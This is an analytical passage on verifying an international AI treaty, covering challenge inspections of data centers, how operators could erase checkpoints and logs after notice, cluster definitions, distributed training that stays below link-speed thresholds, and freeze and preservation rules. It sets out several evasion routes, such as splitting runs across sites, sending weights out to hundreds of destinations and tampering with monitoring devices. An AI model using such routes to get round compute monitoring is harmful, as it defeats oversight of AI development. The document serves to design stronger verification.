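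Suppose each accelerator costs $2 an hour to own and run. Leaving 100,000 of them idle would cost $2.4 million for 12 hours and $24 million for five days. If the company were 60 days into a training run on them, destroying every copy of the model would waste the $288 million it had already spent on computing.

An operator who wanted to continue the run would therefore have a strong reason to keep at least one checkpoint somewhere. Inspectors are more likely to find that checkpoint than to catch the job while it runs. But a government might accept losing the run to avoid exposure, and if a copy has already gone elsewhere, it would lose very little by erasing the one on site.

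### Records held by others

After a stop, the electricity supplier may still have meter readings. These could show that a site drew 100 MW day and night for two months and then, an hour after notice, dropped to 20 MW.

Such readings would not prove that the site had been training a model, because answering users' requests also takes power. Detailed measurements might help. In Lablup's cluster, chip activity dipped about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the system saved a checkpoint. But smoothing can remove such patterns from the power draw, and *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes software that eliminated the power pulses caused by training. Scher and Thiergart think a chip's work would be difficult to identify from its power use if a well-resourced state wanted to disguise it.

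A sudden drop in grid power does not prove that the computers stopped. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Virginia drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected from the grid after a power line failed, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. They had switched to backup generators. An inspector would need the generators' fuel and running records as well as the utility's data.

Grid records may improve for reasons unrelated to treaties. In July 2026 US regulators ordered the first enforceable reliability standards for large computing sites. An industry alert in May had listed instrumentation among seven essential actions for such sites, according to MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* (2026).

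If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills should show how many it used and for how long, but not necessarily what it computed. A developer that owns its cluster would have no such bills.

Contractors may have more detailed records. Five organisations, including the chip supplier and the storage supplier, shared the monitoring data from Lablup's cluster. Lablup used bursts of traffic to the storage system to identify all 523 checkpoint saves, without opening the checkpoints. If such data survived outside a suspected site, inspectors could use it to work out when a run had taken place, even after the operator had erased the model.

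Chip sales help check how much equipment a site should have. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also think states can learn the broad scale of each other's investments in chips and power without cooperation. They do not think states can reliably learn what the chips compute without it.

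Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews might fill that gap. Baker and colleagues point out that these need no new technology, but that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Interviews also take time to arrange, and a government could brief or intimidate the staff first.

The main weakness of these outside records is that the inspected state may control whoever holds them. A government that can order a data center to delete its logs may be able to give the same order to the local utility or cloud provider. Records in another country, such as a foreign chipmaker's sales ledger, are harder for that government to reach.

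The table combines the measurements and estimates for a site with 100,000 accelerators. It assumes that the operator starts removing evidence as soon as it receives notice, with 100 technicians on the cables and 20 crews on the racks.

| Evidence | After 10 minutes | After 12 hours | After 5 days | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running job | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Chip memory | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
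| Logs and checkpoints on site | Possibly unreadable | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Copy of the model elsewhere | Possibly complete | Possibly complete | Possibly complete | Possibly complete |
| Network cables | Nearly all in place | About 70% unplugged | Gone | Gone |
| Chips and racks | In place | About 60 racks gone | About 600 racks gone | Gone |
| Cooling and power supply | In place | In place | In place | Perhaps partly removed |
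| Records held abroad | In place | In place | In place | In place, unless routinely deleted |

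## Drawing a perimeter around networked computing

All the heavy equipment in a data center stands inside a fence, so inspectors who want to count chips can draw a perimeter much as they would at a chemical plant. A training run is harder to enclose because its chips may sit in several buildings or regions, its checkpoints may be stored elsewhere, and its engineers may never visit any of these places. A building used for the run may also house machines rented by dozens of unrelated companies.

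### The chemical rules on a campus

In an invented example, a state suspects a campus where a 900 by 600 metre fence encloses two data halls, a substation and an office. The owner uses half the campus's chips for a prohibited training run and rents the rest to 30 customers. A third hall, 40 km away, works on the same run over a fibre link.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requested perimeter would run 10 metres or more outside the fence and enclose at least 57 hectares. It would include the chips, local storage, power supply and the near ends of the cables leaving the site. Inspectors could count the racks, and exit monitoring would show whether lorries had carried any away.

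The third hall would be outside. Because the perimeter has to be continuous, enclosing all three halls would require a strip of land 40 km long. Even at 20 metres wide, the strip would cover 80 hectares, more than the campus, and cross the property of people who have nothing to do with AI. The accusing state would do better to make a second request.

The chemical exit rules do not cover data. The nearest equivalent of exit monitoring for data would be a log of how much traffic leaves on each cable and where it goes. Inspectors would see the link to the third hall in such a log, but encryption could hide the contents of the traffic.

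The 30 customers also complicate managed access, which would have to protect the secrets of companies that nobody suspects and that may not know an inspection is under way.

### Building, cluster or workload

A treaty could instead draw the boundary around a cluster, or around a single workload or customer account wherever it runs.

| Boundary | Who can draw it | How inspectors could check it | What it exposes about others |
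|---|---|---|---|
| Building or campus | Any state with satellite images | Walk the fence, count racks and watch the gates | The equipment of every tenant |
| Cluster | The operator, or an inspectorate with a register of chips and links | Trace cables, compare serial numbers and measure link speeds | Other users of the same cluster |
| Workload or account | The cloud provider or the customer | Compare job logs, bills and traffic records from every site | Little, if the provider keeps customers' records separate |

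An accusing state can usually see only the building, but to draw a perimeter around the cluster, it would need to know which machines the cables connect. Scher and colleagues propose that each state register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its larger clusters, and update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could check declared clusters against the register, but it would not include undeclared ones.

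The workload most closely matches what a limit on training prohibits, but it is the hardest boundary for an outsider to draw. Without a whistleblower, an accusing state is unlikely to know the name of an account. A customer could also split a run among several accounts or providers, and inspectors would need the providers' records to reconstruct it. The most practical request would probably name a building and give inspectors the right to follow its links to other sites.

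Scher and colleagues try to make the boundaries of the building match those of the cluster. Their draft agreement would move larger clusters into declared facilities, forbid states from using more locations than can be monitored, and discourage mixing AI chips with other computers. But owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to inspect, with more tenants at each.

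### Definitions and their edge cases

The draft's term for a set of chips that needs monitoring is a "covered chip cluster". It means a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as networked if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are "physically co-located".
- The links between separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
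- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because that many would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

Any such threshold creates odd cases near the limit. Three eight-chip servers in one building are a covered cluster, but two are not. If two unrelated tenants of a building each own 12 chips, they exceed the limit only when counted together, and it is unclear which of them would have to move or declare anything.

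Suppose an operator has 16 chips in each of two towns, with a 20 Gbit/s link between them. The chips fail the first two conditions and meet the third only if the operator has networked them to work together. An inspector can check the location and the link with every machine switched off, but needs records or live traffic to show that the chips work together. The draft also forbids states from breaking up clusters or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring, so inspectors would again have to show why someone moved the chips.

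The US government once used a much narrower definition. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report a computing cluster only if its machines were in a single data center, had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, and were connected by "networking of over 100 Gbit/s", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) put it. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the capacity threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 chips. A company could have escaped the definition by putting half of its machines in another data center.

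A rule proposed in 2024 kept the capacity figure but raised the link-speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. The wording quoted in *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, contains no single-site condition. It covers machines "transitively connected" by such links, so if A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. A large cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the order's definition but not the proposed one. Another order revoked the original on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

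### Training across distant sites

Definitions based on fast links assume that training needs them. Ordinary large-scale training does need them, because all copies of the model exchange results at every step. *Agora* (2026), which proposes training over the internet, says that large-scale training normally requires a fast network with a fixed layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator.

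Google researchers have greatly reduced the need for a fast network. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. At each step, a group sends one of the model's 24 fragments to a central program, the syncer, which merges the groups' versions of that fragment and returns the result. The chips keep computing while the data travels, and exchanging the whole model takes 24 steps.

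*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) tested its training method on a 12-billion-parameter model, using eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in one place. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the researchers had not reserved the extra bandwidth that a serious attempt would use. The links carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which existing connections between data centers can usually supply, according to the paper.

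The table gives the bandwidth, in Gbit/s, that would keep the chips computing 95% of the time in simulations of a smaller model with 5 billion parameters. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the traffic further, and in a separate test it barely affected the model's quality.

| Sites | Time per step | Ordinary training | New method, 16-bit | New method, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
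| 8 | 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |

The new method stays far below both 25 and 100 Gbit/s. With two sites and slow steps, even ordinary training of this small model would stay below the 25 Gbit/s threshold.

Larger models need more bandwidth, but they often take longer over each step. If the requirement rises in proportion to the number of parameters and falls in proportion to the step time, then for eight sites and 4-bit messages it is roughly

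0.84 × (parameters / 5 billion) / (seconds per step).

For a model with 2 trillion parameters and 20-second steps, this gives about 17 Gbit/s, still below the draft's threshold. That extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Training the 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) took about 3 × 10^22 operations, or 3% of the prohibited amount, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token.

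Other groups have reported similar progress on small models. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes training an 800-million-parameter model on eight chips over links of 0.3 Gbit/s. The model matched one trained over 100 Gbit/s links. Without compression, training over the slow links would have taken more than 150 days. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports a 7-billion-parameter model that performed as well as a centrally trained one, using a method that also needs less memory at each location. *SPICE* (November 2026) offers a way to limit the loss of quality as the number of separate copies of the model grows.

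These methods weaken the argument for leaving groups of 16 chips unmonitored. If 100 such groups could work together without loss, they would reach 10^24 operations in about a week, instead of the two years one group would need. The model's quality might suffer, since Douillard and colleagues saw a slight decline with 16 groups and did not test 100. The syncer is another gap, because it holds the merged model but runs on ordinary processors, so a building that housed only the syncer would contain no AI chips to count.

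*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a related version of Scher and colleagues' agreement. The draft treaty would restrict further research on distributed training, but existing methods are public.

### Limits on link speed

A much lower speed limit might still separate training from inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers with two chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second.

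They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second, about 1/3,000 of the 25 Gbit/s in the draft's definition. They also tried to evade it with an earlier form of DiLoCo, in which the servers exchanged results only every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm. An operator could spread the traffic more evenly, so they added a second alarm for traffic above 2 gigabytes in an hour.

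The limit has to apply between small groups of chips inside the data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips answering text requests needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,390 such groups, with combined traffic of roughly 16 Gbit/s. That is several times what the 12-billion-parameter training run needed, so inspectors who measured only the volume of data leaving the campus could miss a distributed run. They might learn more from where the data goes, since answers go to many users and training data goes to a few other sites.

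Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their version is easy to fake, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. It also cannot stop training within a single group, and some newer training methods need less communication. Their experiment used four chips, so it provides little evidence of how a large commercial site would behave.

### Finding the other sites

Inspectors can follow a link only if they have found at least one end of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how detection changes with site size. The table applies their figures to 10,000 H100-equivalents, divided in three different ways.

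| Division | Power at each site | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 10 sites of 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 sites of 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

They conclude that investigators can find most sites of 10,000 or more if nobody has tried to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. As part of the evidence, a program that searches satellite images identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller data centers are also harder to find through electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power as they do. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

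Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state is actively hiding them. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more than these public estimates suggest.

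### One inspection becomes several

Dividing a run among sites also protects it from an inspection. Douillard and colleagues designed their method to survive hardware failures, so if one of eight groups stops, the other seven continue. A replacement group can join by copying the model from any working group. In the same way, an operator could disconnect a site when inspectors arrive and continue the run elsewhere.

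The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a state to grant access within 24 hours after the inspectorate calls for an inspection. Suppose inspectors call for access to the invented campus at 09:00 on Monday and enter at 09:00 on Tuesday. By 15:00 they have traced a cable to the third hall and called for access there, which the state can delay until 15:00 on Wednesday. The third hall would then have had 54 hours of warning since the first call, instead of 24. If 20 crews can remove 120 racks a day, they could remove 270 racks in that time instead of 120.

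Simultaneous notice would avoid the extra 30 hours, but the accusing state would have to know about the third hall beforehand. A treaty could instead make notice for one site apply to every site linked to it. The inspected state would then have to open the third hall on Tuesday morning as well, even if the inspectors did not yet know where it was. That rule would need a limit, since almost every data center connects to others through the internet. It might cover only sites that had exchanged large amounts of data with the suspected cluster in the past month.

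Neither arrangement would protect checkpoints, because the operator could order every site to erase them within minutes of the first notice. Simultaneous inspections mainly protect the evidence that chips and cables provide. They also give inspectors more chances to find a mistake. If each of ten sites independently had a 10% chance of failing to erase its copy, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%. The real chance may be lower, because a single command could erase all ten copies or fail at all ten sites.

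At ten inspectors per site, inspecting ten linked sites would take 100 people and ten sets of equipment. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one state's territory, unless its Executive Council changes the limit. If each site counts separately, ten linked sites would use up half the annual allowance, and 100 would take five years. Counting a linked group as one inspection would solve this, but an accuser could then use a weak claim of a link to search many unrelated sites.

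### Clusters that cross borders

The same draft requires the state where a site is located to grant access. If the third hall were across a border, the inspectorate would need access from two governments, and inspectors acceptable to each inspected state and to the state that requested the inspection. The draft's inspection article has no procedure for linked sites. The two 24-hour periods could run at the same time if the inspectorate called for both inspections at once, but one government might comply while the other waited for a court warrant.

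Approval could be harder to get than access. The treaty draft requires a majority of a 15-member council to approve an inspection. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and its decisions to act require consensus. So either country could apparently block an inspection of a cluster partly in its own territory.

The company that owns the chips and the customer who rents them may be in other countries. Their governments have no veto under the draft treaty, but their cooperation may still matter. The host state can open the building and order the local operator to hand over its logs, but it may have no power over a foreign customer who holds the only encryption key.

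Some places cannot easily join a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. If the third hall were in a state without one, inspectors could measure the traffic at the campus end of the cable but would have no right to enter the building at the other end.

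## Freezing a site and preserving its records

Inspectors could enter every building of a linked cluster on the same morning and still find that the disks had been erased. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected plant can keep working while the team travels, and its government mainly has to record what leaves by vehicle. A freeze rule is stricter because it lists activities the inspected party must stop once it learns of the inspection. When applied to records, it is a preservation duty, which requires the party to stop deleting, altering or moving specified records or equipment from a given moment.

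### The one-hour rule for missile bases

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had one of the strictest freeze rules. Inspectors flew to the other country and, within four hours of landing, named the base they wanted to see. No later than one hour after the time set for naming it, the base had to stop moving anything the inspectors might want to count. It could not send away missiles, mobile launchers or bombers, or any closed vehicle large enough to hold a missile. Crews could not open closed silo doors, start fitting or removing warheads, or put submarines into dry dock.

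The host had up to 24 hours to bring the team to the base. If it took the full 24 hours, the freeze covered the last 23.

The negotiators kept the disruption small. Ordinary cars could come and go because they were too small to hold a missile, and crews could still deal with an emergency involving a missile or submarine. Once the inspectors had chosen particular launchers, the restrictions on the others ended.

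A government might have emptied a base before the inspectors landed, so if fewer than half of the base's deployed land-based missiles were there, the team could choose another base or go home without using up one of its ten annual inspections of that kind.

A data center could apply much of this to its racks, which also need a lorry to move them. But a size limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk in a pocket, and an operator can erase a checkpoint in far less than an hour. The rule also depended on inspections taking place. Both countries paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

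### Seals, blocked accounts and deleted messages

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, often looks for evidence that a company could delete in seconds. Its officials arrive unannounced at companies they suspect of fixing prices. They can seal rooms and cabinets overnight, and they ask the IT department to block the email accounts of key staff. Companies have a duty to cooperate actively, according to *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024). The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstruction.

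| Company | Year of fine | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | 2008 | A seal on a room showed signs of opening | €38 million |
| Suez Environnement | 2011 | An employee broke a seal | €8 million |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding | 2012 | Staff reopened a blocked email account and diverted incoming messages | €2.5 million |
| International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) | 2024 | A senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages | €15.9 million |

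E.ON suggested innocent explanations for the state of its seal, including the effect of a cleaning product, but the EU's courts upheld the fine. The Commission had to show that someone had broken the seal, but not that anyone had gone into the room or taken a document.

In the Czech case, the inspectors had the passwords of four accounts changed so that nobody else could log in. The IT department changed one password back the same day. It could also redirect new messages, so the block depended on the staff's willingness to respect it.

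The IFF employee deleted messages exchanged with a competitor after learning that the inspection had begun. Steptoe's *High cost of obstruction and benefits of cooperation* calls this the first such case to centre on deleted social media messages. IFF helped the Commission recover them and was fined 0.15% of its turnover, according to Inquirer's *EU fines fragrance firm 15.9M euros for 'deleting WhatsApp messages'*. The maximum fine would have been about €106 million. The Law Society of Ireland's *Fine a warning on 'dawn raid' data deletions* (2024) reported that the Commission had halved the fine.

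In these cases, the inspectors were already in the building when the company learned of the inspection. That was still enough time for one person to delete messages from a phone. IFF could recover the messages, but an operator that had destroyed the only encryption key to a disk could not recover the data, even if it later cooperated.

### Ordering a company to keep data

A regulator can also order a company to preserve data without sending anyone to the building. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, requires its members to have a quick procedure for this. Authorities can order whoever holds specified data to keep it intact for up to 90 days, renew the order, and require the holder to keep the order secret.

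If the data is abroad, one member country can ask another, through a contact point that must be available day and night, to preserve it. The second country then has the data kept for at least 60 days while the first prepares a formal request to see it.

The convention separates preserving data from disclosing it. Nobody outside the company reads the data when it is first preserved, so the authorities can act before settling disputes over secrecy. An AI treaty could likewise have the operator preserve its records at once and negotiate managed access later.

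The convention itself would be of little use against a government breaking an AI treaty. It deals with criminal investigations, and a member can refuse a foreign request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. The United States has joined, but China has not. The preservation rules cover only existing data and do not require a company to create records it would not otherwise keep.

Regulators have begun issuing preservation orders to AI companies. In January 2026 the European Commission ordered the social media platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, after Grok produced sexual images of minors. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content,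 according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

The Commission has also asked whether competition law should give it an explicit power to order companies to preserve records. Hogan Lovells' *A new pitch for EU Antitrust* describes the replies. Supporters thought an order could be less intrusive than a raid, provided the Commission limited the order's scope and duration. But a majority expected higher costs and more administrative work. Some warned that companies might keep too much for fear of penalties, or breach an order while trying in good faith to follow it. BusinessEurope's *Revision of EU Antitrust Procedural Rules* (2025) opposed a stand-alone power.

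### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A New York court imposed a much broader preservation duty in 2025. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted records of ChatGPT's answers. In January the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users had deleted. On 13 May, when the company had still made no commitment, the judge ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

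OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The order came 111 days after the January hearing, so most of the chats that users deleted in between were probably gone before the preservation duty began.

The order covered users of the free version and most paid plans, as well as business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stored their data.

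The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider. It wrote that compliance was "not a switch-flip", because keeping the data required engineering work, infrastructure changes and computing resources. It estimated that the work would take "months of engineering time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*.

OpenAI also objected on privacy grounds. Users could no longer rely on it to delete a conversation about a relative's health or immigration status. It already held tens of billions of conversations that could be sampled, and it argued that the publishers had not shown why they also needed the deleted ones.

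The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it permissible to infer that some users deleted chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Arms inspectors would want deleted files for the same reason, because even a large sample of what an operator chose to keep may leave out the records it wanted to hide.

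OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named. Starting with that narrower duty might have been better, but it required the publishers to know which domains to name.

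OpenAI stored the preserved chats separately and restricted access to a small, audited legal and security team. Some users may doubt that access to such data will remain restricted. In a related dispute that December, OpenAI was fighting orders to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT logs (OpenAI, 2025).

Under an AI treaty, operators would have to build in advance a system for freezing their records, because there would be no time for months of engineering once an inspection had been called. Inspectors would have to test the system.

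### The freeze in the draft Article X

Scher and colleagues include a partial freeze in Article X of their draft agreement. A state must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection. In the meantime, other member states may watch the site, and their officials may search any people or vehicles that leave. The chemical rules exempt people and their private cars from such searches, so an engineer carrying out a disk would be more likely to be caught under this draft.

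If the nearest officials were at an embassy six hours away, a quarter of the 24 hours would pass before anyone searched a bag. Unlike New START, the article has no rule that binds the site in the meantime.

Article X also does not cover data, so it does not forbid the operator from deleting files, sending them out by cable or changing a running job. It bans "deliberate concealment measures" only when they impede satellites or other remote means of verification.

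*Article X*, the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same 24-hour limit. It would let the treaty's own inspectorate search people and vehicles too, which might help where no member state had officials nearby. The IAEA's general rule for complementary access also uses 24 hours, but neither draft has an equivalent of the IAEA's two-hour rule. For declared clusters, Scher and colleagues want something stronger. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until remote monitoring is good enough.

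A state could have much more than 24 hours' warning if its accuser asked for an explanation first. The dispute procedure in Scher and colleagues' draft gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification because digital developments spread quickly, and they say even five days may be too long. With another 24 hours before access, the accused could have six days to erase its records, and longer if the council took time to decide. A preservation duty would therefore need to start when the state receives the request for an explanation, not when the council calls the inspection.

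### What a data center would have to stop

The table outlines a freeze for a site where inspectors suspect a prohibited training run. The freeze would begin with the notice and cover each item until the inspectors released it.

| Subject | What the operator must do | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion jobs | Suspend them, and protect encryption keys from destruction | Hiding deleted items from users' own view |
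| Checkpoints | Keep every existing one | Deleting some of those saved later, on an agreed schedule |
| Logs | Stop overwriting old entries | Normal logging |
| Outbound copying | Hold bulk transfers, and record the destination and size of the rest | Answers to users |
| Hardware | Keep chips, drives and cables where they are | Replacing failed parts, if the old ones stay on site |
| Training job | Save its state and settings, then pause it | Inference and small jobs |

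Storing checkpoints costs little compared with the chips. Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters produces a 25-terabyte checkpoint every 33 minutes. It would produce about 44 checkpoints, or 1,100 terabytes, a day and 5,500 terabytes in five days. At an assumed $20 per terabyte a month, storing all five days' checkpoints would cost about $110,000 a month. The operator might not have that much free space, though, so the schedule could let it keep all the old checkpoints and only one in ten of the new ones.

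Outbound copying is harder to control. A site with 100,000 chips might send about 16 gigabits a second of ordinary text answers. If the freeze only capped total traffic at that level, the operator could stop serving users and send out the model's 4 terabytes of weights in

32,000 / 16 = 2,000 seconds,

or 33 minutes. A limit for each destination would work better. With 10 gigabytes a day per destination, the operator would need 400 destinations to send the whole model in a day, and the traffic log would list them. It could still prepare hundreds of fake customer accounts, so inspectors would have to check who was behind the busiest ones. The rule would also interrupt honest customers' backups, unless they went to another site under the same freeze.

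Pausing the training job is the most drastic measure. Without a pause, a very large cluster could complete a prohibited run in about six hours, well before inspectors arrived. But pausing destroys some evidence, because inspectors would find the chips idle whether or not the operator had violated the treaty. The operator should therefore save a checkpoint and a list of running jobs first. Pausing is unnecessary if the suspicion concerns the number of chips or a run that has already ended.

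### Harm to customers and operators

A freeze would affect people who had nothing to do with the suspicion. All 30 tenants on the invented campus might be unable to delete their own files for several days. If a company had promised to erase a client's data within 30 days, a five-day freeze could delay the erasure to day 35. This is a much smaller intrusion than the 136 days of the ChatGPT order, as long as the inspectors release the tenants' data promptly.

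If the treaty exempted all tenants from the freeze, as the court exempted some of OpenAI's customers, the operator could hide incriminating files. It assigns the accounts, so it could move the files into one that appeared to belong to a hospital. A safer compromise would be to freeze everyone's storage for the first day and release each tenant's once inspectors had checked the size of its files and the number of chips it had used. Inspectors looking for a training run have little need to read the files or what users typed into a chatbot.

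Companies that rent chips for training would lose time as well as privacy. At $2 per chip per hour, pausing 100,000 chips for 24 hours would cost $4.8 million. If a rival used all 20 challenge inspections the draft allows each year against sites of this size, the total would be $96 million, even if every accusation were false. For a company racing to release a model, the 20 lost days might matter more than the money.

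The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council consider making a state pay some of the costs if its accusation was abusive. An AI treaty could add a fund to compensate innocent tenants. It might also require stronger evidence for a pause in training than for a ban on deleting records, since a ban on deletion does far less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

### When the order is the warning

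The most serious difficulty is that an order to stop deleting files may prompt a guilty operator to delete them. The operator could erase everything within minutes and say the files were gone before the order arrived.

If the treaty already gives 24 hours' notice of access, sending a freeze order with that notice gives the operator no extra warning. Without the order, the operator would be free to delete files during those 24 hours. The concern about tipping off the operator is stronger when the order comes earlier, for instance with a request for clarification, or when inspectors could have arrived unannounced.

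One option is for the inspectorate to send the order first to a device at the site, as a coded message. The device would withdraw everyone's permission to delete files or encryption keys, record the time, send the inspectorate a list of what was stored, and only then alert the staff. Boyer and colleagues proposed something similar for centrifuge plants, with cameras that would switch on when the IAEA announced a visit.

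The operator physically controls the building, however, and could tamper with the device or keep a second storage system that the device did not cover. Scher and colleagues think current remote-monitoring technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. The operator could also stop the device by cutting the power, but that would leave the disks intact and give inspectors an obvious reason to ask about the outage.

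Drills would make the signal less useful to a violator. Suppose the device triggers a one-hour freeze at a random time each month, and a real inspection happens once in ten years. Only one freeze in 121 would be real. An operator that wiped its disks every time would destroy its own work once a month. If it instead waited an hour to see whether the freeze was a drill, its files would already be locked when a real inspection came. Drills that blocked only deletion would cost almost nothing, but pausing 100,000 chips for an hour each month would cost $2.4 million a year. Drills would not help if a council member had already told the government about the real inspection.

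Inspectors could also secure copies of the site's records held by third parties before they contact the site. A secret preservation order of the kind the Budapest Convention allows could go to a cloud provider, a network company or a contractor that holds monitoring data, so that the suspected operator would learn nothing until those records were safe. This works best when the holder is in a country that wants the inspection to succeed, because a provider under the accused government's control might reveal the order within minutes.

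If these measures fail, the treaty can still penalise missing records. A missing log proves little without a freeze, because data centers routinely overwrite their logs, but once a freeze is ordered, any deletion after the recorded time of the order is itself a violation, whatever the file contained. The E.ON case rested on the same principle. In civil cases, American courts are more cautious, and may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Inspectors with limited access to the staff would find intent very difficult to prove, so a treaty would probably need the stricter rule, with some allowance for disks that fail on their own.

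The penalty would also have to be large enough. A fine of €16 million would hardly deter a company from hiding a training run that cost $288 million, and no fine would deter a government that ordered the run. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Executive Council respond to violations by requiring more monitoring, making a state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a penalty for its own missing logs.

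## Records made before an inspection is requested

If the duty to preserve records begins only when an inspection is requested, an operator who acts quickly may already have erased them. Researchers have therefore proposed collecting evidence continuously, before anyone is under suspicion, and immediately giving inspectors proof of what each record contains. Inspectors could then check work weeks after it was done. Deleting files after learning of a visit would help the operator little, because inspectors would already know which files should exist.

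### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design. Firmware (built-in control software) on each AI chip would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the operator's storage. If the moments were predictable, the operator could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short code. Changing even one number in the copy would change the hash, but nobody could work out the weights from the hash. The firmware would store the hash on the chip or send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

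The operator would keep the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints for every model. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their hashes and ask the operator which training run had produced each snapshot. The same data and settings should lead to almost exactly the same weights, so a false account should fail to reproduce the snapshot. Repeating a whole run would take about as much computing as the original, and Shavit left the design of a reliable check that takes less as an open research problem.

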